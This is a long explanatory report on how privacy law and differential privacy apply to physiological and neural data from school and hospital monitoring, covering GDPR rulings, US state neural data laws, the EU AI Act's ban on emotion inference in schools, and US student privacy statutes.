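Suppose a school wants to publish the mean heart rate of 30 pupils. The program first limits each value to between 50 and 150 beats a minute, so one pupil can change the mean by at most 100 ÷ 30, or 3.3 beats. It then adds noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero. The scale of the noise is the largest possible change divided by ε. At ε = 1 the scale is 3.3 beats, and the published mean will be within ten beats of the true one 95% of the time. This is accurate enough to distinguish a gym lesson from a test, but not to compare two tests.

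The same method can't protect an individual alert, because a patient's alarm has to depend on that patient's data. With one person instead of 30, the scale of the noise becomes 100 beats per minute, and no nurse could use the reading. Differential privacy suits statistics and model training.

Technology companies and the US Census Bureau already use differential privacy, according to NIST, the US standards agency. NIST warns that vendors may promise that re-identification is impossible, and has published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) to help organisations assess such claims. A school should at least ask for the value of ε, the period it covers, and whether the guarantee protects all of a person's readings or only a single one.

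### Why continuous release is hard

Each release uses up some of the protection. Under the simplest rule, basic composition, the epsilons add up. If the school publishes a mean every minute for six hours and wants a total ε of 1, each of the 360 releases gets an ε of 1/360. The noise scale rises from 3.3 to 1,200 beats, which makes the published means meaningless. To bring the noise scale back to 3.3 beats, the school would need 10,800 pupils wearing wristbands.

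Vendors can avoid this problem by making a weaker promise that could still be labelled "ε = 1". Research on continuous release usually defines privacy by comparing two streams that differ at only one time step, as in *Private Continual Counting of Unbounded Streams* (2025). This definition protects a single minute of a pupil's data. One minute affects only one of the 360 means, so the scale stays at 3.3. But for the pupil's whole day, the limit rises from 2.7 to e^360, which is too large to be meaningful.

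| What the school publishes | What ε = 1 protects | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| One mean for the six hours | A pupil's whole six hours | 4.7 beats |
| 360 means, Laplace noise | A pupil's whole six hours | 1,700 beats |
| 360 means, Gaussian noise, δ = 0.00001 | A pupil's whole six hours | About 300 beats |
| 360 means, Laplace noise | One minute of a pupil's data | 4.7 beats |

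Gaussian (bell-curve) noise does better over many releases because it grows with the square root of their number, but it is still far from workable here. Publishing one mean for the whole period works far better, although daily releases would add up to an ε of 180 over a school year.

For running totals, such as the number of alerts on a ward so far, a better method is the binary tree mechanism. The program counts alerts in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 minutes and so on, and adds noise once to each block. It can then get the total after 300 minutes by adding four blocks, of 256, 32, 8 and 4 minutes. Suppose a ward has at most one alert a minute and runs the program for a year at ε = 1. The noise in any total has a standard deviation of at most about 123 alerts. If the program instead added noise to every minute's count and summed the results, the standard deviation would reach about 1,025 alerts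 by the end of the year.

This method also protects one minute of data at a time. In November 2026, Harrison and Leeman proved that no method's error can grow more slowly with the length of the stream than the tree's does, even if the method sees all the data in advance. Engineers can still reduce the error by a constant factor, but they cannot improve on that growth rate for anyone who wants minute-by-minute figures about a small group and strong protection for each person in it.

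### Accuracy and fairness

Developers object that less data makes models less accurate, and that the errors harm patients. The ICO accepts that models generally improve with more data, and the law requires them to be accurate enough for their purpose. But the loss of accuracy can be small. When Ganesh and colleagues kept under a fifth of the values in a bank's marketing data, accuracy fell by only 2%, and when they kept about a sixteenth, it fell by 5%. Hospital data may not shrink as easily, but a developer who says that every reading is essential should have tested that claim.

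The objection about fairness is stronger. Ganesh and colleagues expect minimisation to remove mostly data that resembles the majority, because that data is the most repetitive, and so to leave minorities more exposed in the data that remains. Added noise also distorts results most for small groups. If three of the 30 pupils have a heart condition, the noise scale for their mean is 33 beats, ten times the scale for the whole class. The school could not use that mean to check whether the wristbands worked properly for those three pupils.

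Researchers can make datasets more representative by separating testing from everyday use. For testing, they can recruit volunteers from the groups that existing datasets lack, ask them for detailed recordings and protect those recordings properly. Collecting more data from everyone would not correct the imbalance, since doubling a sample that is 77% male leaves it 77% male. Once the system works, the thousands of people who use it every day can provide much less data.

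### When the right amount is none

Sometimes there is no need to collect any data. If a system doesn't work, its data can't serve the stated purpose, so a school has no case for recording EEG to detect emotions while the best models are barely more accurate than guessing. Even a sensor that works is unnecessary if a questionnaire or a teacher's observation would do as well. It is also unnecessary if the school can't say what it would do differently after seeing the scores.

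Surgical wards can justify continuous monitoring because nurses can act on a low oxygen reading. A school that is unsure could run a short trial with volunteers and set a date for deleting the data before the trial starts. The trial should compare wristbands with asking the pupils.

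## Which signals and inferences the law treats as sensitive

The legal duties of a school or hospital depend partly on whether the law classes the data it records as sensitive. Suppose a 15-year-old wears a wristband at school that records her pulse, skin conductance and movement, and after a term a model infers that she is depressed. In the EU that inference is health data, even if it is wrong, and the school may not process it without a specific legal ground. Six US states have passed laws on neural data since 2024, but most of these laws apply much more clearly to an EEG headband than to a wristband. Any protection she has in those states comes mainly from older rules on health data.

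### Signals, inferences or uses

Lawmakers can protect a kind of signal, such as recordings of brain activity. Companies can easily tell whether such a rule applies to them, since anyone selling an EEG headband knows that it records EEG. But the rule doesn't cover a pupil's wristband, even if it reveals her depression better than a headband would.

A law can instead protect a kind of inference, such as any conclusion about mental health, whatever sensor it came from. That covers conclusions drawn from the wristband's data, but her recording contains no conclusion until somebody analyses it, so lawmakers have to decide whether the stricter rules start when the model runs or when she puts the wristband on.

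Laws can also restrict how data is used, such as by forbidding schools from excluding pupils because of an inferred illness. José Muñoz argues for this approach in *Govern neurodata by how it’s used, not where it’s from* (The Transmitter, 2026). Muñoz, who contributed to a legal brief supporting Guido Girardi in his case against Emotiv, thinks it would protect people without halting basic research. The drawback is that the recordings still exist, and someone has to foresee the harmful uses.

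### Health data and biometric data in the EU

The GDPR forbids processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent, medical care, and some research and public-interest purposes set out in law. A hospital can usually rely on the exception for medical care. A school using the wristband would probably need explicit consent, which the Swedish regulator refused to accept for attendance cameras.

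The GDPR treats health data as a special category and defines it as personal data about physical or mental health that reveals something about the person's health status. Its preamble includes information about a person's physiological state, whatever the source. A pulse reading on a hospital ward clearly qualifies, but the same reading in a classroom is a harder case. In 2015, under the law that preceded the GDPR, Europe's data protection authorities advised that a simple reading such as a step count might not be health data on its own. They did count readings that someone could use to draw conclusions about health, as well as the conclusions themselves, accurate or not.

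The pupil's depression score is therefore health data. An attention score from the same wristband probably isn't health data, unless the school treats it as a sign of a condition such as ADHD. *Beyond neural data* (Magee, Ienca and Farahany, 2024) notes that the EU's list of sensitive data omits emotional states and preferences, however personal they are.

Biometric data is a separate special category with a narrower test. The data must result from technical processing that allows someone to identify the person uniquely, and the organisation must be using it for that purpose. If the school used the pupil's pulse pattern to check that she hadn't swapped wristbands with a friend, it would be processing biometric data in this sense. If it used the same pattern only to estimate her mood, it would not, even though the pattern might still identify her. (The EU's AI Act has its own, wider definition.)

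### Facts revealed indirectly

The EU Court of Justice has interpreted the special categories broadly. Case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law under which officials published online declarations of interests that included the name of their spouse or partner. The court held that publishing the name counted as processing special-category data because a reader could deduce the official's sexual orientation from it, even though names are not themselves a special category.

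Two later rulings went further. In a case about Meta (C-252/21, 2023), the court held that when data on people's visits to websites and apps could reveal such facts, it didn't matter whether what the data revealed was accurate or what the company intended. It added that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the prohibition covers the whole set. In a case about an online pharmacy (C-21/23, 2024), it held that orders for non-prescription medicines were health data even though customers might have been buying for someone else, because a probable link to the customer's health was enough.

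These rulings make it difficult for a school to argue that a depression score is only a guess. They don't settle whether the raw wristband recording is health data before anyone runs a model on it. Anyone can work out what a spouse's name or an order for medicine suggests, but inferring depression from a term of pulse readings requires a trained model, which may barely work. The UK's ICO advises organisations to consider how certain an inference is and whether they are deliberately drawing it. On that approach, a school that plans to look for depression should treat the recordings as health data from the start. A school that only wants to know which lessons students find dull has a stronger argument that the recordings are not health data, but that argument weakens as the models improve.

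### When coded recordings stop being personal data

These rules apply only to personal data. Suppose the school replaces the pupil's name with a code, keeps the key and sends the recording to a software company. The recording is still personal data for the school, because the school can use the key to identify her. Whether it is personal data for the company was disputed until the court ruled in *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P) in September 2025.

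That case concerned an EU banking agency, the Single Resolution Board, which had sent coded comments from shareholders and creditors to the consultancy Deloitte. The court held that coded data is personal data for a recipient only if the recipient has means it could reasonably use to identify the person. But the agency could identify the people itself, so when it collected their comments, it had to tell them who would receive the data. The pupil's school would likewise have to name the software company in its privacy notice, even if the company could never identify her.

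Physiological recordings fit this test badly because the signal itself can link a coded recording to a person. If the company can match the coded recordings to named ones from last term, they are personal data for the company too. A company with no other recordings of the class has a much stronger case that they are not. The same file can therefore become personal data when a company buys another dataset or a better matching program.

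In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the digital omnibus, a package of amendments that would write a version of this test into the GDPR. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that couldn't reasonably identify the person, even if a later recipient could. The package would also add an exception for special-category data that remains in an AI training set after the developer has tried to keep it out. A leaked draft would have limited the special categories to data that "directly" reveals a sensitive fact, which would have undone C-184/20, but the Commission left that out of the published proposal. In February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities urged legislators to reject the new definition of personal data. The court's test applies unless the Parliament and the Council adopt that definition.

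The proposed definition would matter most for archives and foundation models. A developer who downloaded coded EEGs could more easily claim that the GDPR did not apply, and a patient who wanted their recording removed would have fewer rights to rely on.

### Neural data laws in six US states

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, so most of the new legislation comes from the states. *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* (Pluribus News, July 2026) counted five states with neural data laws. Delaware became the sixth when its governor signed HB 380 on 2 September, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act*. The wording for the first four states below comes from *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* (Victory, 2025). For the two newest laws, a dash marks a point to check in the statute.

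| State and start date | Definition | Nerves covered | Does inferred data count? | Main right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, August 2024 | Measurements of nervous system activity that a device can process | All | Not excluded, but the data may have to be for identification | Consent before processing |
| California, January 2025 | Measurements of nervous system activity | All | Not if it comes from non-neural information | To limit use, where a business infers characteristics from the data |
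| Montana, October 2025 | Data that neurotechnology captures, or measurements of nervous system activity | All | Non-neural information, such as pupil width, movement and breathing rate, is excluded | The protections of the state's genetic privacy law |
| Connecticut, July 2026 | Any measurement of central nervous system activity | Brain and spinal cord | Not excluded | Consent before processing |
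| Delaware, January 2027 | Neural data, as a kind of sensitive data | – | Yes, if a company uses it to reveal a sensitive category | Consent before processing |
| Vermont, January 2028 | Neural data, as a kind of sensitive data | – | – | To contest certain profiling decisions |

Vermont's governor approved a separate act, H.814, in May 2026. DRM's *Data Privacy, Technology and AI* describes it as a statement of neurological rights, including freedom of thought and protection from unauthorised interventions with neurotechnology.

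Lawyers disagree about whether Colorado's law covers neural data that isn't used for identification. The statute makes neural data part of a wider category, "biological data", which covers only data that someone uses, or intends to use, for identification. Victory thinks this limit applies to neural data, and Fortune (2024) reported the same when the governor signed the law. Magee and colleagues at one point treat the limit as applying only to non-neural data. If Victory is right, the law now covers very few consumer products, since their makers measure attention or sleep and rarely try to identify anyone. Montana's law may be similarly narrow, because the legislature added neural data to a genetic privacy act without changing the act's definition of the organisations it binds. A headband company that handles no genetic data may therefore be outside the law.

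Connecticut's law, by contrast, applies to businesses that control sensitive data, according to *Neural Data State Tracker Chart* (Spivack and Victory, 2025), so it could cover even a small start-up with a few hundred headband customers.

### The pupil's wristband under state law

Consumer privacy laws generally bind companies and exempt public schools, so this example assumes that the wristband's manufacturer holds the pupil's data for its own purposes. Connecticut's neural data provision would not apply, because pulse and sweat readings do not measure the brain or spinal cord. Montana's would expressly exclude her movements and would probably exclude the other readings as "downstream physical effects" of nerve activity. A lawyer could argue either way in California and Colorado, because skin conductance reflects the activity of nerves outside the brain that control the sweat glands, but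 the wristband measures the skin and not those nerves. Victory notes that, under the broadest definitions, even moving a computer mouse might produce neural data.

The older health categories protect the depression inference better. California treats personal information that a business collects and analyses "concerning a consumer's health" as sensitive. Colorado, Connecticut and Montana list data revealing a mental health condition. Delaware's amended law covers the inference most directly. It includes mental health status, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Delaware joins the “fun,” amends state consumer privacy law* (2026). Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation* explains that an inference counts if a company uses it "to reveal or identify" a sensitive category. From January 2027, the manufacturer would need opt-in consent to infer her depression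 in Delaware.

The neural provisions matter more for attention scores, which the health categories usually don't cover. In Connecticut, a company needs consent to process EEG from a pupil's headband, but the neural provision doesn't cover a similar score calculated from a wristband, even though the pupil would have little reason to care which device the score came from.

State privacy measures also differ in who can enforce them. Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) found that most neural data bills before state legislatures that year relied on attorneys general, while bills in Illinois and Vermont would also let individuals sue. Only the attorney general can enforce Vermont's general privacy act, which takes effect in 2028.

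### Bills in California and Congress

California has also considered a bill to restrict what employers do with brain data. CalMatters' *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026) reported on 10 August that the bill had passed the Assembly and most of its remaining stages. The bill concerns workers, so it would not help the pupil even if it became law, though a school has much the same power over her as an employer has over its staff.

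According to CSIS's *When Thought Becomes Data*, the federal MIND Act, introduced in September 2025, would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) set up a commission to report on gaps in the law, good practice and the powers the FTC needs. The Act would not give anyone new rights, and Congress does not appear to have passed it. For now the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive handling of neural data, but Antonopoulos, in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*, notes that the agency has to apply those tests case by case and can't directly regulate medical devices.

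### Solove's argument

Daniel Solove, a privacy law scholar, thinks the states have chosen the wrong target. Solove (2026), in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, calls protection for neural data necessary but "far from sufficient". His argument runs as follows:

1. Legislators pass neural data laws because they want to protect the privacy of the mind.
2. Many of the definitions are too narrow, because they cover the brain and spinal cord but leave out other nerves.
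3. A better definition would not be enough, because AI can infer a great deal about mental activity from data that isn't neural, including data about the body.
4. Protecting the mind therefore requires a different approach to collecting and processing personal data in general.

The second premise is overstated for the first four laws, since only Connecticut's is limited to the central nervous system. But California and Montana exclude so much non-neural information that the practical result may be similar. Solove could drop this premise and lose little, because the argument depends mostly on the third.

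Two neuroscientists, Cohen and Halassa (2026), draw on experience in their field to support the third premise. In *The brain is overrated, part 2*, they argue that makers of everyday wearables mostly want to measure the mind, and can often do it better through the body than the brain. They also point out that three decades of research have not produced a brain scan that can diagnose depression. This doesn't mean that wristbands can diagnose it, but Solove needs only the weaker claim that non-neural data can reveal about as much as neural data, which seems right for consumer devices.

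*The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* (Solove, 2026) extends the argument to all sensitive data. It cites research that inferred people's race from their Facebook likes with 95% accuracy, their political party with 85% and their drug use with 65%. Those figures match a 2013 study by Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, which reported them as AUROC scores, not accuracy. Random guessing scores 50% on that measure, so the drug result is too weak to identify individual drug users, but the race result is strong.

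Solove argues that a law that ignores inferences lets companies infer what they may not collect, while a law that counts them might make almost anything sensitive, with no way to know in advance what is. The EU court counts inferences, accepting this breadth and uncertainty to prevent evasion. Taken literally, its rulings could require explicit consent for a supermarket loyalty card, because shopping can reveal illness. Courts will probably avoid that result by finding some inferences too remote, but companies will then have to guess where the limit is.

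In *Data Is What Data Does*, Solove (2024) proposes that protection should depend on the harm and risk of collecting, using or transferring data. Such a rule would protect a pupil better than a list of sensitive data if a regulator applied it before her school bought monitoring wristbands. It might protect her less if the manufacturer assessed its own risks, or if she had to prove harm that appeared only years later, when she applied for insurance. Although a list is crude, it applies before any harm has occurred.

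### The case for neural-specific laws

*Integrating Mental Privacy within Data Protection Laws* (2024) argues that ordinary privacy law often fails to protect mental privacy, and that legislatures should write rules for neural information as they have for genetic information. The comparison is useful, but it doesn't support rules based only on the type of signal. The main US statute on genetic discrimination, from 2008, applies to a specific kind of data but works largely by restricting what employers and health insurers may do with it.

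Neural recordings may also become much more revealing than other signals. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste, in *Mental privacy*, note that brain implants can already translate neural signals into speech and intended movement, which no wristband can do. They also write that consumer devices on the scalp can infer emotion and inner language. That claim is too strong for a classroom headband, given how poorly EEG models identify emotions. But a law specific to neural data makes good sense for patients with implants.

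Narrow laws are also easier to pass. Colorado's passed the House 61 to 1 and the Senate 34 to 0, according to *US State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* (Collins, 2026). A bill to rethink privacy law altogether would be much harder to pass. But a narrow law can leave the public thinking that legislators have dealt with mental privacy, which may make a broader law seem less urgent.

### Cognitive biometrics

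As a compromise, Magee and colleagues propose replacing "neural data" with "cognitive biometric data", meaning neural data together with other data from the body that could be processed to infer mental states such as thoughts, emotions and intentions. Legislatures could add the term to the definition of sensitive data in their existing privacy laws without writing new ones.

This definition would cover the pupil's pulse and skin conductance as soon as the wristband recorded them, and would treat an attention score the same way whether it came from a wristband or a headband. It would not cover an inference of depression from her messages or shopping, so it addresses only part of Solove's objection.

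Magee and colleagues reviewed the privacy policies of 17 companies that sell brain-computer interfaces, fitness wearables or virtual and augmented reality headsets. Only Apple said explicitly that it encrypted biometric data so that its own staff couldn't read it. At least nine companies share de-identified or aggregate data with third parties. The researchers recommend a minimum standard of informed consent, data minimisation, purpose limitation, rights to see and correct data, and security. They also recommend that, by default, the raw signal stay on the user's device or be sent with end-to-end encryption. They would apply strict controls to de-identified data too, which would close the gap in EU law for coded recordings.

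A right to correct data may matter more for inferences than for raw signals. A pupil could use it to challenge the conclusion that she is depressed, but she has no use for a right to correct her pulse.

One objection is that this approach covers too much. Heart rate can always support some inference about stress, so every fitness watch would hold sensitive data. Magee and colleagues accept that the scope is wide and propose that regulators issue guidance on doubtful signals. This seems workable for consumer products, which are their main concern. Hospitals would need an exception for routine care, because otherwise staff would have to ask for mental privacy consent before taking a pulse.

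### UNESCO, the European Group on Ethics and the OECD

UNESCO adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* in Samarkand in November 2025. Farahany and Ienca had served on the expert group that wrote the first draft, which used the term "cognitive biometric data". The text stresses informed consent and warns that unequal power may undermine it in some settings, according to Stanford Law School's *Who Owns Digital Thoughts?* (2026), but it creates no enforceable prohibitions. In announcing the text, UNESCO advised against using neurotechnology on children and young people for anything other than treatment, because their brains are still developing. Under this advice, schools would not use EEG headbands to score attention, but hospitals could still monitor children for seizures.

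The European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission, wants EU data protection law to define and protect both neural data and the inferences drawn from it. In its September 2026 statement on AI and neurotechnology, the group also recommended safeguards where those inferences affect important decisions, and a review of whether existing EU rules are adequate (ERA Portal Austria, *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance*, 2026).

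The group's reasoning, set out in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*, covers individual recordings and also the devices, cloud services, models and business practices that let companies reuse them. This broader view fits the history of the Temple archive, where no single data transfer explains how hospital EEGs came to train consumer products. But a law protecting inferences from neural data would still not cover a depression score computed from wristband data, unless it defined neural data very broadly.

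The OECD's October 2026 paper on neural data focuses more on how companies and regulators work. LaCasse reports in *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues* that the paper drew on 16 companies in six countries. The companies sorted their data into physiological, non-physiological and inferred data, plus additional information such as device details. The paper recommends that governments clarify how the law classifies neural data and who is responsible for it, set common standards, and build secure ways of sharing it. An OECD analyst said rules should reflect the context, since clinics and researchers use different tools and face different risks.

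Jared Genser, a lawyer for the Neurorights Foundation, noticed that the companies reported dealing with medical device regulators but almost never with data protection authorities. Device regulators mainly check whether a product is safe and works as claimed, and are much less likely to ask whether its maker should be inferring a pupil's mood. The UK's data protection regulator plans to publish draft guidance on neural data for consultation in early 2027.

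## Rules for monitoring in schools

Laws on sensitive data let a school monitor its pupils if it has a legal ground for doing so. But since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned schools and universities from using AI to infer students' emotions from bodily signals, even if the students and their parents agree. The United States has no such ban. Its federal law mostly governs what happens to a recording after a school has made it, and often lets the school share it with a vendor without asking the parents.

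### The EU ban on inferring emotions

The ban is in Article 5(1)(f) of the Act and covers workplaces as well as education. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set out four conditions, all of which must hold:

- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service for this purpose, or uses it.
- The system infers emotions, and does so from biometric data.
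- This happens in a workplace or an educational institution.
- The system is not intended for medical or safety reasons.

The vendor and the school can each violate the ban on emotion detection in education. The ban covers public and private institutions at every level, online or in person, and extends to applicants during admission. It applies to a language app that detects emotions if a school requires students to use it, but not if a student chooses to use it at home.

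The AI Act's preamble justifies the ban on emotion recognition in schools and workplaces partly on the grounds that the science is weak, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even the same person is inconsistent. It also argues that students and workers depend on the institution that would be monitoring them. The Swedish regulator made a similar argument about dependence in the Skellefteå face recognition case, but it had to examine one school's consent forms after the monitoring had taken place, whereas the AI Act's ban applies regardless of consent.

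The Commission reads the medical and safety exceptions narrowly. It defines therapeutic use as the use of a medical device with a CE mark, which is the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. It defines safety as protecting life and health, which excludes preventing theft or fraud. A school must have an explicit need, check whether something less intrusive would work, and limit whom it monitors and for how long. It may not use the data for any other purpose.

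The European Commission specifically rules out systems for detecting burnout or depression in schools, even when the aim is to protect pupils' general well-being. A school in the EU therefore could not legally use a wristband to look for depression in a 15-year-old, however accurate the wristband was.

### How the ban applies to particular systems

The table applies the guidelines to systems that a school might consider.

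| System | Position in an EU school | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EEG headband that scores attention | Probably banned | EEG counts as biometric data, and the guidelines object to inferring students' interest and attention |
| Wristband that reports stress or anxiety | Banned | General stress monitoring is neither medical nor safety use |
| Camera that detects a pupil falling asleep | Not banned | Fatigue is a physical state, not an emotion |
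| Eye tracking in an online exam, to catch cheating | Not banned, but high-risk | It follows the gaze without inferring emotion |
| The same eye tracking, also reporting anxiety | Banned | It now infers emotion |
| CE-marked device for treating a particular pupil | Allowed if strictly necessary | Medical exception |
| Program that judges mood from written answers | Not banned | The content of a text is not biometric data |

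SetEasy, the Chinese system that assigns classroom seats, fits several rows of the table. Its counts of yawns and dozing describe visible behaviour and tiredness, which the EU ban does not cover. But it combines these counts with pulse and skin conductance to produce an engagement score, which an EU school probably could not use.

The ban also covers designs that students might accept. When Dutch students discussed attention wristbands, their teacher suggested that only the student should receive the signal. The Commission allows something similar for role-play, such as training actors or teachers, as long as the results can't affect anyone's assessment. It doesn't extend this exception to ordinary lessons, so a school that handed out such wristbands would probably break the law even if no teacher saw a score.

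The ban does not cover students who buy a mood-tracking watch for themselves or parents who buy a headband for homework. The Act also exempts systems that researchers build and use solely for science. A European university could therefore still study classroom EEG, subject to data protection law and ethics review.

### Where the ban is unclear

The European Commission's guidelines are not binding, and they leave authoritative interpretation to the EU Court of Justice (*Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025). The court does not appear to have ruled on the ban yet.

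The most important unclear case is whether attention counts as an emotion, because most classroom products claim to measure it. The preamble's examples of emotions include happiness, anger, shame and satisfaction, but not attention, although the list is open-ended. The Commission gives the example of a school inferring attention, but it already describes the school's tool as "an emotion recognition AI system", so the example doesn't settle the question. A vendor could still argue that its headband measures concentration and is not an emotion recognition system.

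The vendor could also cite the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which places a system that detects when a driver "loses focus" outside emotion recognition. But the draft explains loss of focus as drowsiness, falling asleep or sudden illness, which hardly describes a pupil daydreaming in class. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), gives a system that monitors the attention of students or teachers as an example of the banned practice, with no further condition. A school would therefore be unwise to rely on the vendor's reading.

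The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* identifies several other gaps. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring "emotions or intentions", but the ban mentions only emotions, so it might not cover a system that predicts from students' faces who intends to drop out. The Commission and the Dutch data protection authority think the ban covers intentions too. The Forum also finds it unclear whether mood counts as emotion. The Commission's 2026 draft suggests that it does, because its examples of emotion recognition include a smartwatch that uses heart rate and voice to tell whether the wearer is sad, curious or bored.

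Some products detect emotions only as a secondary function. If a school uses that function, the exam example in the guidelines suggests that the ban applies. It is less clear whether the ban applies if the school leaves the function switched off. According to a footnote in the guidelines, the ability to infer emotions may be enough to trigger the ban when a company places a system on the market, so the vendor could be breaking the law even if the school is not.

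The AI Act's definition of biometric data, unlike the GDPR's, does not require that the data identify anyone. The Commission therefore counts eye tracking, heartbeats and EEG as biometric data. But the Act's preamble calls for reading the term in the light of the GDPR. If a court did so strictly, the Forum warns, many emotion recognition systems would fall outside the ban. Raw EEG might still qualify as biometric data, since programs can match it to a person, but data from a wristband that kept only one average skin conductance value per lesson might not.

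### High-risk systems and their start dates

The Act allows most other AI systems in schools but classes some as high-risk, which must meet extra requirements. The legal text at artificialintelligenceact.eu lists four such uses in education: deciding admission or assigning students to institutions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests. Emotion recognition that is exempt from the ban, for example under the medical exception, is also high-risk.

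Physiological data could enter several of these systems. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* describes software that places pupils in special education programmes using IQ tests, psychologists' reports and medical history. That software is already high-risk, and adding the result of an EEG test for ADHD would not change that. A camera that looks for bullying in corridors is not high-risk under the education heading, because the pupils there are not taking a test. A learning companion that adjusts text and pace for pupils with dyslexia or ADHD also falls outside that heading, as long as it doesn't determine grades or assess learning.

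Before selling a high-risk system, the maker has to assess its risks, check the training data for bias, document how it works and test its accuracy. The school has to assign competent staff to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell students when it helps make decisions about them. A public school must also assess the effect on students' fundamental rights before first using the system. The European Commission says a vendor can't avoid the high-risk class just by having a person make the final decision.

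These duties were to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed them by 16 months because technical standards and national supervision were behind schedule. It did not postpone the ban on inferring emotions.

| Date | What applies in schools |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Ban on inferring emotions |
| 2 August 2026 | Official powers to enforce the ban, and a duty to tell people when emotion recognition is in use |
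| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for education and emotion recognition systems |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Unless they are intended for public authorities, systems already in use before December 2027 come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly. A private university that installs exam software in November 2027 could therefore use it indefinitely without the new safeguards. A public university that buys software intended for public authorities at the same time would have until August 2030 to comply. The exemption gives vendors a reason to sell before December 2027 and to avoid significant design changes afterward.

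### Enforcement so far

A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides whether public bodies can be fined, so a state school may face no fine even if its supplier does.

Enforcement began slowly. Member states had to name their supervisory authorities by August 2025, but by March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Sources disagree about when enforcement became possible. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2025, while the European Commission's review of the banned practices gives 2 August 2026. The law firm Sorainen (2026) also gives the later date for the start of enforcement by the Commission's AI Office and national authorities. Both dates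 have some basis because the Act's rules on penalties took effect a year before its rules on market surveillance.

Denmark completed its first inspections for banned AI practices in September 2026. The Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) mentions telemarketing as one of the sectors. No authority appears to have announced a penalty against a school or a maker of classroom sensors. This may mean that European schools are obeying the ban or that nobody has checked whether they are.

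Data protection authorities could act against emotion recognition even before the AI Act's ban. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Hungary's authority ordered Budapest Bank in 2022 to stop analysing emotions in voice recordings. The authority treated the recordings as ordinary personal data but still took into account that the employees depended on the bank. A pupil could make a similar complaint under the GDPR about a system that the AI Act does not cover.

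### What US federal law does with a pupil's recording

A 12-year-old at an American public school might wear an EEG headband in class while a tracker on her screen follows her gaze, with the vendor storing both recordings under her name.

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) of 1974 protects education records, which are records directly related to a student that a school, or someone acting for it, maintains. Stored physiological recordings would qualify, but a live attention score that nobody saves probably would not. The student's parents can inspect the records within 45 days of requesting them and ask the school to correct anything inaccurate or misleading. The school generally needs the parents' written consent to disclose the records to anyone else, but FERPA does not require their consent to make the recordings.

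The consent rule also has a large exception. A school may treat a vendor as a "school official" if the vendor does work that the school's own employees would otherwise do, has a legitimate educational interest in the records, and remains under the school's direct control in how it uses and keeps them. Schools share data with many of their software suppliers on this basis, but a school may have little control in practice if it has simply accepted the vendor's standard terms. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the ethical use of artificial intelligence and data* (2026) similarly warns that technology providers may have more control over educational data than the schools and teachers who generate it.

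FERPA stops applying once the data is properly de-identified, and the vendor may then use it to develop products. There is a good argument that deleting the pupil's name would not be enough. FERPA's regulations treat a biometric record as identifying information if it contains a biological or behavioural characteristic that a machine can use to recognise someone, and EEG and eye movements can both be used this way. A vendor would probably dispute this reading, because the regulations' examples are more familiar characteristics, such as fingerprints and iris patterns.

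Parents can do little if a school breaks these rules. The Supreme Court held in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002) that individuals can't sue to enforce FERPA's limits on disclosure. Parents can complain to the Department of Education, whose main sanction is to withdraw federal funding. That threat is unconvincing because cutting off a school's money would hurt the pupils the law is supposed to protect.

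The Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment (PPRA) comes closer to regulating collection. In programmes that the Department of Education funds, a school can't require a pupil to submit to a "survey, analysis, or evaluation" that reveals any of eight sensitive matters, including mental or psychological problems, unless a parent consents in writing. The PPRA clearly covers a questionnaire about depression. It arguably also covers software that infers depression from EEG, because the software analyses the pupil, but Congress wrote the rule with questions in mind. It probably doesn't cover an attention score unless the school uses the score to look for a disorder such as ADHD.

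The PPRA also lets parents withdraw children from certain physical examinations, but only invasive ones, meaning those that expose private parts of the body or involve an incision, insertion or injection. An EEG headband does none of these things, so this right does not apply to it, regardless of how much it reveals about the student.

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires vendors of commercial online services to obtain a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. EEG data counts as personal information when the vendor links it to the child's name or account. The FTC, which enforces COPPA, allows a school to consent in the parents' place if the vendor uses the data only for the school's educational purposes. An EEG headband company that wanted the recordings for its own commercial purposes would need consent from the parents.

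The FTC amended its COPPA rule in 2025 and gave most companies until 22 April 2026 to comply. Personal information now expressly includes biometric identifiers that can be used to recognise someone automatically, such as iris and gait patterns. Companies need separate parental consent to disclose a child's data to third parties unless the disclosure is integral to the service, which the FTC says does not include disclosure to train AI. Companies may not keep children's data indefinitely.

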